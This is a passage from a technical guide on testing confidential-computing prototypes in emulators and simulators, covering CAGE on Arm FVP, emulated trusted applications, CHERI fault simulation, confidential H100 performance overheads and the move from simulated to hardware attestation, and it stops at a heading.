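Other software provides the authentication step that devsec leaves out. DMTF, the industry body that maintains SPDM, publishes an open-source emulator called `spdm-emu`. Its two ordinary programs exchange SPDM messages over a network socket, one requesting authentication and the other responding as a device would. QEMU, a machine emulator, can connect an emulated NVMe storage drive to such an external responder. The operating system inside QEMU can then send an SPDM request to the drive's mailbox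 and get a proper reply.

The messages, signatures and session keys in such an exchange are real, so a corrupted signature should cause a failure. The device's identity is fake, as in the example prototype, because its private key is an ordinary file. The exchange also covers only authentication and key agreement. Combining an SPDM emulator with the devsec sample's stream code would produce a properly authenticated imitation device, but the "secure" link status would still depend only on the enable bit.

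### Arm's platform model and the CAGE prototypes

Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform (FVP) is a ready-made emulator of a whole Arm computer, related to the Fast Model that Li and colleagues used. It runs firmware and operating systems much as a chip would, and it can emulate Arm CCA's memory table. Unlike devsec's status register, the emulated check looks up each access in the table and refuses forbidden ones. If the firmware writes a wrong entry, the wrong access succeeds and a test can catch the mistake.

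Researchers relied on the FVP to design a GPU TEE before suitable Arm hardware existed. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented *CAGE* in 2024, Arm's scheme for giving Realms access to a GPU was a high-level concept without finished hardware. They designed CAGE to provide this access with CCA's existing memory table, for GPUs that share memory with the CPU, as most Arm GPUs do.

The GPU driver is a large program, and CAGE leaves it outside the TCB. A confidential task runs as follows:

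1. The untrusted driver on the host prepares a stub task. This contains the GPU program and a description of its data buffers, but none of the secret data.
2. CAGE's firmware closes the GPU's control registers and the task's code to the rest of the machine. It then uses a signature from the user to check that the host has not changed the code.
3. The firmware replaces the stub's buffers with buffers inside the Realm that hold the real data, and checks that no other task is hiding on the GPU.
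4. The GPU runs the task under a memory table of its own, which lets it reach that Realm's data but no other Realm's.
5. The results stay in the Realm. The firmware clears the GPU's caches and returns control of the GPU to the driver.

Testing this properly would take an Arm chip with both the memory table and a GPU whose accesses go through it. No such chip was available, so Wang and colleagues built two prototypes.

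#### A memory check without a GPU

The first prototype ran on the FVP, with Linux as the host's operating system and CAGE added to Arm's standard firmware. The FVP had no model of a GPU that shares memory with the CPU, so Wang and colleagues used the FVP's test engine, a simple emulated device that reads and writes memory by DMA. The emulated SMMU, Arm's version of an IOMMU, checked the engine's accesses against the memory table.

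The evaluation of this prototype uses nine attack scenarios, including a host that reads the GPU's buffers and another device that tries to reach them by DMA. For most scenarios, the paper explains why the design blocks the attack but does not give the number of attempts.

The substitution affected at least one test. A malicious driver might put a forbidden address into the GPU's page table, which translates the addresses that a GPU program uses. The test engine may have no page table of its own, so Wang and colleagues tested this attack on the SMMU's translation table, which has a similar structure. The SMMU's table is a reasonable substitute when checking CAGE's rules, but the test doesn't show how a real GPU handles a bad entry.

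#### A GPU without a memory check

The second prototype ran on Arm's Juno R2 development board, which has a real Mali-T624 GPU but an older processor without CCA. Wang and colleagues replaced each missing instruction that CAGE needed with one they expected to take about as long. For example, they wrote to an unrelated privileged register instead of one that controls the memory table. The board ran real GPU programs with an average overhead of 2.45%, but it did not check the GPU's memory accesses against a CCA table. Li and colleagues had divided their work on Realms in a similar way.

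So no machine in the study ran a real GPU behind the memory check. The FVP results support the claim that CAGE's firmware fills in the tables correctly in the cases the researchers tried. The board results support an estimate of the performance overhead. Wang and colleagues conclude that CAGE "securely provides GPU support for Arm CCA". That conclusion also depends on their threat model, which assumes that the GPU can be trusted and that its memory accesses go through the check.

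The two prototypes leave some of CAGE's protections untested. The test engine runs no GPU programs, so it can't show whether secrets remain in a GPU's caches after a task. The Juno board could show this, but its memory was never closed to the host. CAGE's defence against a fake GPU relies on the hardware's control registers having fixed addresses, and Wang and colleagues cite the board's manual for this. That may be correct for the Juno board, but an engineer using another chip would have to check it.

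#### How Graviton's position differed

Graviton also relied on emulation, but its design requires changes to the GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver. Wang and colleagues list it among the designs that need customised GPU hardware.

CAGE needs no hardware mechanisms beyond those Arm has specified, and Arm supplied its emulator. The emulator could still be wrong, but Arm has a reason to keep it consistent with the chips. CAGE adds only 1,301 lines to the firmware, and these could run on a suitable chip with modest changes. The researchers could then repeat their attacks with a real GPU. Graviton's designers had no manufacturer's model of their changes and no planned chip on which to repeat their tests. When a design has been evaluated by emulation, reviewers should ask who wrote the emulator and whether anyone is building the hardware it imitates.

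### The models side by side

The devsec row describes the version from July 2025.

| Model | Real parts | Faked parts | Absent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX simulation mode | The program and its cryptography | The SGX instructions, including those that produce reports and keys | Memory protection, a processor's secret keys and exception handling inside the enclave |
| Intel's RemoteAttestation sample in simulation mode | The program and its exchange of messages | The enclave's evidence and Intel's attestation service | Any check that the processor is genuine |
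| Linux devsec sample | Linux's shared code for discovering devices and managing streams | The root port, the device, the TSM and the "secure" status | Authentication, keys, encryption and data transfer |
| DMTF's SPDM emulator | The SPDM messages and their cryptography | The device and its identity | A chip that protects the private key, and encryption of the PCI Express link |
| Arm's FVP, as CAGE used it | The firmware and operating system | The processor, the memory check and the test engine that replaces the GPU | A GPU, realistic timing and protection from the computer's owner |
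| Juno board, as CAGE used it | An older Arm processor, a Mali GPU and its driver | Instructions that take about as long as the missing CCA ones | The CCA memory table and its checks |

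## What tests in simulation can establish about behaviour, bugs and speed

Testing a software model is most informative about the code that engineers will keep when they replace the model with hardware. In the example prototype, this includes the key-release service and the code inside the CVM that builds and checks messages. If that code mishandles a request on a laptop, it will probably mishandle the same request on a confidential server. After a failure, a tester can also pause the program and inspect its memory, which a production TEE should prevent.

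### Tests worth running

Most of the useful tests are negative tests, in which the tester tries something forbidden and checks that the system refuses. The tests in the table suit the example prototype and most designs like it.

| What to test | What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Message order | Sends encrypted weights to the GPU before agreeing on a session key, or repeats a set-up message during a session | An error, with no change to the session |
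| Malformed messages | Sends a wrong length, an unknown message type, or a number where the receiver expects a buffer | Rejection before any code uses the value |
| Replayed messages | Resends an old attestation report or an old block of encrypted weights | Rejection, even though the signature or authentication code is valid |
| Certificates | Presents a certificate that has expired, that its issuer has revoked, or that belongs to another device | No session and no key |
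| Key deletion on reset | Resets the GPU during a session, then sends data encrypted with the old session key | Rejection until both ends have agreed on a new key |
| Failed steps | Makes each step of the exchange fail in turn, then carries on as if it had succeeded | Rejection of every later step |
| Shared memory | Changes the staging buffer after the receiver has checked it but before the receiver uses it | The receiver uses only a private copy that it has checked |

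A test can give good evidence about one component and almost none about another. In the reset test, the driver inside the CVM is real code, so the tester learns whether it discards the old key and negotiates a new one. The simulated GPU also deletes its key, but only because an engineer programmed it to, and a physical GPU might still fail to clear its keys or memory. The tester can rerun the script when the GPU arrives.

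### A negative test in full

A refusal counts as a pass only if the system refused for the right reason. To check that the service withholds the weights key from a machine whose GPU runs altered firmware, the tester should alter the firmware before the simulated GPU hashes it and signs the result. Changing the hash in the signed report would also invalidate the signature, so the service might reject the report at the signature check and never reach the hash comparison. A service that checks signatures but never compares hashes would then pass the test.

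The test below uses a dummy weights key. The simulated CVM, GPU and DPU all start with approved software.

1. Run the normal exchange. The service should release the key. If it doesn't, stop, because it might refuse everything.
2. Ask the service for a new nonce.
3. Change one byte of the simulated GPU's firmware and restart the GPU, so that it hashes the altered version. Leave the service's reference values alone.
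4. Have all three components sign reports that contain the nonce, and send them. The service should refuse, record a mismatch in the GPU's hash and send no key.
5. Restore the firmware, restart the GPU and have all three components sign correct reports with the same nonce. The service should refuse again, because it has already used that nonce.
6. Ask for another nonce and run the normal exchange. The service should release the key.

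Step 5 tests whether the service rejects a nonce that was already used in a failed attempt. A service that marked a nonce as used only after a success would fail this test, and an attacker could make unlimited attempts with one nonce. Step 6 checks that a failed attempt does not lock out an honest machine.

The tester should then check the test by breaking the service on purpose. Removing the hash comparison should make the service give the wrong response at step 4, and removing the code that marks nonces as used should make it give the wrong response at step 5. If the test still passes after either change, it isn't exercising the check that the tester removed.

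A pass is evidence about the service only, because the code that hashed the altered firmware belongs to the simulator.

### Flaws found in emulated phone applications

TEEs in mobile phones provide some evidence on how often bugs found in emulation are real. A phone's TEE runs small programs called trusted applications, which handle jobs such as fingerprint checks and payments. They accept requests from the phone's ordinary software, which an attacker may control. The TEE runs only correctly signed code and reveals little about what that code is doing, so the applications are hard to test on a phone. *TÄMU* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran 67 of them in an emulator instead.

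The emulator runs each application's machine code on an ordinary computer. When the application calls a function that the TEE would provide, such as allocating memory or encrypting data, the emulator intercepts the call and runs its own version, written in Python. Many of these functions follow the published GlobalPlatform standard, so one Python version of each works for several manufacturers' TEEs.

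Other functions are proprietary, and someone has to reverse-engineer them. Mao and colleagues ranked them by how much more code each would make reachable. With only the standard functions and the ordinary C library, the emulator could reach 39% of the applications' code. Adding ten proprietary functions raised this to 90%.

The researchers tested the emulator with programs written to trigger known flaws, and it reproduced all six that they list. Three were type confusions, in which an application did not check a parameter's type and could treat an attacker's number as a memory address. Two were buffer overflows. The last was a race, in which an application checked a value in shared memory and then read it again, so an attacker could change it between the two reads. The malformed-message and shared-memory tests in the table check for these kinds of mistake.

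Mao and colleagues also found 17 new flaws in 11 applications. They found five while developing the emulator and 12 by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They then tried to trigger each flaw on a physical phone:

- Eleven flaws recurred.
- Five were untestable, because the researchers' phones did not support the application and would not load one from another phone.
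- One did not recur.

Eleven of the 12 testable flaws recurred on the phones. Twelve flaws are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to almost 100%. The researchers could see only an error code indicating that the application had crashed, so the result shows that the crashes recur but not that an attacker could exploit each one.

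In the flaw that did not recur on the phone, an application wrote four bytes past the end of a block of memory. The emulator detected this because it puts a guard zone around each block and reports any access to it. The phone manages memory differently, and the overflow did not cause a visible crash there. The phone's copy of the application presumably still contains the mistake, but its effects depend on the memory allocator, which the emulator had replaced.

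Fuzzing in the emulator produced 154 distinct crashes, but 42 of them were not bugs and happened because an application called a function that the emulator lacked. A tester should therefore check whether a crash depends on a faked or missing part of the simulation before reporting it as a bug.

### Why a clean result does not transfer

One input that makes the code misbehave is enough to demonstrate a bug. The same input should cause the failure on the chip if the chip runs the same code and the failure does not depend on anything the simulation fakes.

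Finding no bugs in the model shows that the chip has none only if the testers have examined every relevant behaviour of the model and the model allows everything the chip can do. Fuzzing rarely comes close to examining every relevant behaviour, and a model with faked parts usually leaves out some of what the chip can do.

Fuzzing can find no bugs and still leave most of the code untested, as Mao and colleagues' results show. They fuzzed 30 applications, five times each for 24 hours. The runs covered 16,473 of the 73,500 reachable basic blocks (stretches of code without branches), or about 22%. Fuzzing found no confirmed bugs in the 16 applications from Samsung's TEE, but it covered only 19% of their reachable blocks, so this is weak evidence that they are safe.

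Each attempt also consisted of a single request, so the fuzzer would have missed any flaw that takes a sequence of requests to trigger. It could not have found bugs in the TEE's own libraries, because the emulator replaced them with Python functions. Longer or better-designed tests can improve coverage and include sequences of requests, but testing the libraries would require adding them to the emulator.

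### Simulated physical faults

Testers can also use a model to study faults that would take laboratory equipment to cause on a chip. In a master's thesis with Ericsson, Schreyer did this for CHERI, an architecture that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer. Each pointer also has a tag, a bit that marks it as genuine. An ordinary write over the pointer clears the tag, after which the processor will not use the pointer.

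Schreyer added instructions to QEMU that cause three kinds of fault: flipping a pointer's tag, flipping one bit of its bounds, and writing to memory without the usual check. She changed the compiler as well, so that a C program could trigger a fault at an exact point. After confirming that CHERI's normal protections worked in the emulator, she counted the faults that each attack needed:

| Attack | Bit flips | What the flips change |
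|---|---|---|
| Using a forged pointer | 1 | The pointer's tag |
| Overflowing a buffer | 1 | The bounds of the buffer's pointer |
| Overwriting a nearby variable to change a decision | 1 | The bounds of the buffer's pointer |
| Redirecting the program with a forged return address | 2 | The bounds, then the tag that the overwriting cleared |
| Redirecting the program with a copy of a valid pointer | 1 | The bounds of the buffer's pointer |
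| Using memory after the program has freed it | 1 | An entry in the record of freed memory |

An attacker can skip checks instead of flipping the bounds, but each forbidden write then needs its own fault. The attack needs (*d* − *b*)/*g* + 1 faults, where *d* is the distance in bytes from the start of the buffer to the return address, *b* is the size of the buffer in bytes, and *g* is the number of bytes in each write. With 8-byte writes, it needs five faults if 32 bytes separate the buffer from the return address, and one if the return address directly follows the buffer.

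Schreyer also tried a more complex attack that overwrites several pointers in sequence, but could not make it work. On 64-bit CHERI, two of the arrays the attacker must overwrite take up 1,056 bytes, but the vulnerable program accepts at most 1,023 bytes of input. On 32-bit CHERI the input would fit, but the attacker would have to restore the tags of at least eight pointers. The emulator also helped to show where CHERI makes an attack harder.

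Schreyer's counts are lower bounds because her simulated faults hit exactly the intended bit or instruction, whereas an electromagnetic pulse may also disturb neighbouring bits, and an attacker may need many attempts. The emulator does not model error-correcting memory, which a real chip may use to repair a flipped bit before any program reads it. Schreyer also ran the experiments without the usual randomisation of memory addresses and assumed the attacker had the program's source code. She leaves tests on physical CHERI hardware to future work.

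The result that one fault is enough is therefore about CHERI's design, in which nothing else catches the error if that bit is wrong or that check does not run. A designer can act on this without knowing how often a real fault would succeed. Schreyer suggests adding error correction to the memory that holds pointers and running critical checks more than once.

### Measured overheads of confidential computing

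Speed in simulation is a poor guide to speed on a chip. Intel advises against using SGX simulation mode for performance tests, because the mode replaces the processor's SGX instructions with slower software. Intel recommends testing an optimised build on a processor that supports SGX.

A simulator can also make a TEE look too fast, because it leaves out the time spent on work such as memory encryption. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured this overhead in *Confidential LLM Inference* by running the language model Llama2 7B on Intel processors. The overhead was 4.80–6.15% for SGX and 5.51–10.68% for TDX, compared with the same machine without a TEE. Configuration could matter more than encryption. An Intel setting that divides each processor's memory into zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, because the TEE drivers did not support it. A simulator that treats all memory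 alike would not reproduce this slowdown.

#### H100 GPUs in confidential mode

Chrapek and colleagues also rented H100 GPUs from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential mode. Three other groups have made similar comparisons:

- Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, timed individual operations and trained six image-recognition models.
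- Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made three language models take turns on one GPU.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent a steady stream of requests to two language models.

| Study | Workload | Baseline | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama2 7B, with various batch and input sizes | Non-confidential Azure virtual machine with the same type of GPU | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput |
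| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second | Same type of cloud machine, confidential mode off | 21.8% longer wait for the first token and 15.0% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 requests per second | Same type of cloud machine, confidential mode off | 27.8% longer wait for the first token and 17.5% lower throughput |
| Yang and colleagues | Training on 64 images at a time | Ordinary virtual machine on the same server | 24% lower throughput on average |
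| Yang and colleagues | Training on 1,024 images at a time | Ordinary virtual machine on the same server | 7.3% lower throughput on average |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, swapped in and out of one GPU | Same experiments, confidential mode off | 31–41% lower throughput |

The table gives every loss of throughput as a share of normal throughput, which required converting two sets of results. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as shares of confidential throughput. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that normal throughput was 45–70% higher than confidential throughput. At the low end of that range, the loss is 1 − 1/1.45, or 31%, of normal throughput.

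#### Why transfers cost the most

These differences depend largely on how much data moves between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, the CPU has to encrypt the data in software before the GPU can fetch it. Yang and colleagues found that one processor core could encrypt at most 3.36 GB per second and transfers peaked at 3.03 GB per second. Copying took 5.80 times as long as normal on average, but computation on data already on the GPU took only 0.48% longer, since an H100 does not encrypt its own memory.

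A language model that stays on the GPU has fairly low overhead because its weights are sent there only once, and prompts and answers are small. Swapping models means sending the weights again each time. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Martínez Ibarra and colleagues used, takes up about 16 GB, so loading it at 3.03 GB per second would take at least 5.3 seconds. They found that the loss of throughput came from loading, since each model processed requests at the same rate in both modes once it had loaded.

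Commands to the GPU also become slower. Yang and colleagues found that starting a piece of work on the GPU took 1.42 times as long in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), mostly because the CVM has to go through the hypervisor. This probably helps explain why training slowed less with larger batches, since the GPU does more work for each command.

Programs that use unified memory, in which the GPU fetches pages from the CPU's memory on demand, slowed down the most. Each fetch requires encryption, and the average computation ran about 189 times slower than in normal mode with ordinary copying. An engineer who finds unified memory in a prototype has good reason to remove it before moving to a confidential GPU.

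Transfers do not explain every difference in the table. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4.4–7.5%, while Wang and colleagues measured 15.0%, although both tested a model with about 7 billion parameters on a single H100. The two studies used different processors, models and patterns of requests. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences mattered.

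The overhead also depends on load. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at 32 requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. They treat this point as an anomaly rather than a typical overhead, but a company that planned its capacity from tests at low load could encounter it. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar servers.

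#### One job with three different overheads

Suppose a job on an ordinary H100 spends 1 second copying data and 9 seconds computing, with no overlap. Based on Yang and colleagues' averages, copying would take 5.8 times as long in confidential mode, and computing would take 0.48% longer. This estimate leaves out smaller delays, such as those from slower commands.

Suppose an engineer runs the same job on two simulators. Both use the real encryption code, so copying takes as long as it does on the server. One simulator performs the GPU's calculations on a CPU, which takes 1,000 times as long. The other skips the calculations and returns a stored answer.

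| Where the job runs | Time without protection | Time with protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 + 9 = 10 s | 5.8 + 9.04 = 14.84 s | 48% |
| Simulator that calculates slowly | 1 + 9,000 = 9,001 s | 5.8 + 9,000 = 9,005.8 s | 0.05% |
| Simulator with a stored answer | 1 + 0 = 1 s | 5.8 + 0 = 5.8 s | 480% |

Encryption adds 4.8 seconds in all three cases. The percentages differ because the simulators change how long the rest of the job takes. Even a perfect copy of the encryption code therefore can't make a simulator's percentage overhead match the chip's. A fixed correction factor wouldn't help either, because the right factor depends on how much of each job's time is spent copying and how much is spent computing.

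The engineer can still use the prototype to estimate speed by counting operations instead of timing them. If the simulator runs the same driver and application as the server, its speed does not affect the number of bytes copied or commands sent to the GPU. If the prototype counts 6 GB copied per job, the copying would take about 2 seconds in confidential mode at 3.03 GB per second. That rate comes from one server with a particular processor, so the engineer should measure it again on the server the company rents.

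## Replacing simulated attestation

The example prototype signs its attestation reports with keys stored in files, and the hashes in those reports cover the simulator's programs, not GPU firmware or a CVM's start-up code. The key-release service accepts the reports because the engineer gave it matching public keys and reference values. Anyone who copies the key files can therefore obtain the weights key with a program that uses no TEE.

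### What to keep and what to replace

Most of the prototype's key-release service can stay when hardware attestation replaces the simulated version. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for attestation verifiers, separates the code that checks one platform's evidence from the policy and reference values that decide whether the result is acceptable. Trustee, an existing verifier, has 11 platform-specific modules. A prototype divided the same way needs new modules and reference values but can keep its rules for issuing nonces and releasing keys.

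| Part of the prototype | Keep or replace | What the finished system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Creating nonces and rejecting reused ones | Keep | The same code |
| Rules for releasing the weights key | Keep and extend | Extra conditions on debug modes, firmware versions and missing evidence |
| Message format | Keep if it follows the standard | SPDM measurement messages for the GPU |
| Code that checks each type of report | Replace | A module for each manufacturer's evidence |
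| Signing keys in files | Replace | Keys that never leave the chips |
| The engineer's root certificate | Replace | The manufacturers' root certificates |
| Invented measurements and reference values | Replace | Hashes of the real firmware, and signed lists of approved hashes |

The message format may need little change. NVIDIA's GPU attestation report is a standard SPDM 1.1 measurement message, so a prototype that already uses SPDM can keep much of its parser.

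An engineer can test the new GPU module before the hardware arrives. NVIDIA's command-line tool accepts evidence saved to a file, so a colleague with a confidential GPU could supply a real report. The report's signature and measurements should pass, but the service should still refuse it because it contains a nonce the service never issued. If the service releases a key, its freshness check doesn't work.

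### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is

On an H100, Gu and colleagues found, the GPU's part in attestation goes as follows:

1. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the unique device identity key that it burns into each chip.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change after manufacture loads the next piece of firmware and authenticates it.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. A change to that firmware would therefore produce a different key.
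4. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

A verifier, which can run inside the CVM, then checks the GPU:

1. It collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from NVIDIA's driver.
2. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
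3. It checks the signatures up to the root, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests a report. The GPU includes the verifier's nonce, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. It checks the signature and reads 64 measurement records. Each contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
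6. It reads which driver and VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) are in use, and downloads NVIDIA's lists of approved hashes for those versions. These lists are called reference integrity manifests.
7. It checks the manifests' signatures, using a separate certificate chain and its own copy of that chain's root.
8. It compares each measurement with the approved values, and one mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

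A prototype that gives each device one key and one hash skips most of these steps, so its tests can't show how the service handles a revoked certificate or a manifest with a bad signature. The engineer can add both cases to the simulator by creating an imitation chain of five certificates.

In the prototype, the reference value was one particular hash that the engineer had approved. The reference values in NVIDIA's manifest show that a driver version is genuine, but an old genuine version may contain a known flaw. The company therefore needs to keep its own up-to-date list of the versions it allows.

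Checking a GPU locally still depends on NVIDIA's online services. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a workflow in which the comparison runs on the customer's machine, but the manifests and revocation checks come from NVIDIA. A server without internet access would fail the standard check even if its GPU were sound.

### Inputs that the measurements miss

A correct measurement can still give false assurance if the TEE loads something that the measurement doesn't cover. This happened in WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta built to run AI features such as message summaries on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of which it rated high severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

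Three of the flaws that Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes would have let an attacker weaken the CVM while attestation still passed:

- The CVM loaded environment variables from a configuration file after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used one to load their own code. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous ones.
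- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is available. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device and obtained access to private memory for it. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures.
- WhatsApp trusted the patch level that AMD's firmware reported about itself, and old, compromised firmware could have lied. WhatsApp now takes the level from a certificate that AMD has signed.

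The environment-variable flaw was in ordinary software, so a test on a software model could have found it. The engineer can list every input that the host supplies to the CVM and change them one at a time. Each change should either alter the measurement or cause the CVM to reject the input. To test the patch-level check, the engineer can make the simulated firmware report a newer version than the one in its certificate, which the service should reject. Trail of Bits concluded that negative testing could have caught many of the issues.

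### Tying the GPU's report to the CVM

The example prototype has a flaw that replacing its keys and hashes would not fix. The CVM and GPU both sign the service's nonce, but nothing shows that they are in the same computer. Suppose the provider has two servers. Server X runs the approved CVM, but its GPU has confidential mode switched off. Server Y has a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

1. The CVM on X asks for the weights key, and the service sends a nonce.
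2. The provider passes the nonce to the GPU on Y, which signs a genuine report.
3. The service receives the CVM's report from X and the GPU's report from Y. Both have valid signatures, the right nonce and approved hashes.
4. The service sends the weights key to the CVM on X.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU on X, where the provider can read them.

The attack works if the CVM's software relies on the service to check the GPU. The nonce doesn't prevent it, because both reports are new.

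The solution uses a field in the CPU's report that the CVM can fill with data of its choice. As *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, the processor's signature covers this data as well as the measurement of what the CVM loaded. Intel TDX has a similar field. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses it to nest the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. The field holds only 64 bytes on both processors, so the CVM can store a hash there instead of the whole GPU report:

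*H* = SHA-512(*nonce* ‖ *public key* ‖ *GPU report*)

Here, ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The CVM requests a CPU report containing *H* and sends it to the service with the GPU report and public key. The service recomputes *H* and refuses if the values differ. The provider can no longer insert a GPU report of its own, because only the CVM on X can get its processor to sign a new *H* for that CVM.

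One remaining gap is that the host controls the connection to the GPU, so it could forward the CVM's report request to server Y. The CVM would then put Y's report into *H* without detecting the substitution. To prevent this, the CVM has to check that the GPU that signed the report is the same GPU that shares the CVM's session keys for data transfer.

Sending two reports together does not by itself bind them. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running containers in CVMs, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server and verifies it alongside the CPU measurement. A reviewer of such a design should check whether one signature covers both pieces of evidence or a host could swap one of them.

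A formal proof can also leave this attack out. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a way to attest properties of AI models and verifies the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. The proof does not model a host that moves a GPU from one CVM to another, because it treats the GPU and CVM as one unit and assumes that they exchange keys before the CVM launches. Gu and colleagues instead describe a driver that opens the session from inside the running CVM. They also include reassigned and reattached GPUs in their threat model, so a host adversary could try the attack that the proof omits.

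Even a well-bound attestation report describes the machine at only one moment. *Decentralized Compute* therefore has validators keep checking after startup that each server is in a valid confidential state.

Users of the company's service face a similar relay problem. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an attacker's server that reads a user's request and forwards it to the genuine service. The user gets the expected answer, so has no reason to suspect anything. A valid TLS certificate (TLS encrypts web connections) and a valid attestation report don't help if they belong to different endpoints. The user's software has to check that the attested CVM is the endpoint that decrypts the prompt.

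### Freshness

A report also has to be new. The attestation reports in WhatsApp's system originally contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity. Meta fixed it by including a random number from each TLS connection in the report. Trail of Bits recommends going further and attesting a value derived from the messages that set up the connection.

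The party checking the evidence should create the nonce. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains how to generate a random 32-byte nonce on the virtual machine and collect GPU evidence with it. This suits an administrator inspecting their own GPU. But if the company's service accepted a nonce chosen on the machine, the host could reuse the nonce from an old report and submit that report again.

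Nonces should also expire, but a short lifetime can cause failures when other services are slow. Intel's Trust Authority, an online verifier, can check a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU together, but it relies on NVIDIA's attestation service for the GPU. If that service takes too long, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel recommends that client software retry. Each retry should use a new nonce, since extending the old one's lifetime would give an attacker longer to use it.

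### Attesting a whole rack

Large models run on many GPUs, any of which could expose the weights. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack. If each reported 64 measurements, as an H100 does, the GPUs alone would produce 4,608. The verifier would also need evidence from the CPUs and the NVLink switches that connect the GPUs.

If the service only checks each report separately, a host could submit one good GPU's report several times or leave out the report of a GPU that would fail. The service should therefore know which devices to expect and require exactly one report from each, all with the same nonce. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes a tool that can verify evidence from GPUs and NVLink switches together with a nonce.

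These checks still don't show how the devices are connected, because attestation may not cover the NVLink routing tables. It didn't on Yin and Wang's Blackwell server. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, write that the industry still has to solve the problem of binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution. They also mention inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. An engineer who has verified one CVM and one GPU should treat a rack as a new design problem.

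### The order of replacement

The CPU should come before the GPU, because the GPU's evidence reaches the service through the CVM. Without a genuine CPU report, the service has no assurance about the software that collected that evidence. A reasonable order is:

1. Replace the code that checks reports, and test it on recorded evidence from real chips.
2. Move the prototype's CVM code into a real CVM and replace the simulated CPU report. Keep the simulated GPU and use a dummy weights key.
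3. Attach a confidential GPU and verify its certificates, revocation status and measurements.
4. Bind the GPU's report to the CVM's report and to the encrypted session, then try the relay attack with a second machine.
5. Set up a new production service that has never trusted the simulator, and only then give it the real weights key.

The DPU's report can wait if everything that passes through the DPU is already encrypted between the users and the CVM.

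The earlier negative test, which altered the simulated GPU's firmware, needs to change because a real GPU only loads firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The engineer can instead install a genuine driver version that the company's policy excludes. The service should refuse that driver even though its hashes match NVIDIA's manifest.

### Keeping the simulator out of production

The most important rule is that the test and production services should have separate trust anchors, the root certificates they use to verify attestation evidence. The production service should contain only the manufacturers' roots, so that simulated evidence fails the signature check however the service is configured. If it also contained the simulator's root, disabled by a setting, one wrong configuration file could let anyone with the simulator's keys obtain the weights.

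A chip in debug mode can still produce a genuine signature, so the policy must reject debug mode separately. NVIDIA's documentation includes an example policy that fails by default and passes only if every result comes from a GPU with secure boot on and debugging disabled. That condition is also met when there are no results, so the company should also check the number of GPUs.

Missing evidence should count as a failure. When NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token for the combined check. That is the right behaviour, but it means an outage at NVIDIA could stop new servers from receiving the weights key. An engineer under pressure may be tempted to fall back on the CPU report alone or to skip the check. The host can block network traffic at any time, so it could trigger such a fallback deliberately.

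No public incident report seems to describe a production service that accepted a simulated or debug TEE by mistake, but published code shows how this could happen. NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training models across several organisations, has included a class called `GPUAuthorizer` whose documentation calls it "just a fake implementation" that the real one will replace later. The class accepts an appraisal policy but supports only an empty policy file. An engineer who saw only the class's name might assume that it checked the GPU.

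Test settings can also appear right beside real ones. In August 2024, the GitHub user clauverjat published the output of an NVIDIA test script (*Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*). The script combines a local GPU verifier with a CPU verifier in a "test" environment, and its expected result is successful attestation. This is reasonable in a test, but a developer who started from a copy of the script would inherit the test CPU check.

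Before each release, the company can send its simulator's evidence to the production service and confirm that the service rejects it. The company should do the same with evidence from a real GPU in debug mode and with a request that contains no GPU evidence.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

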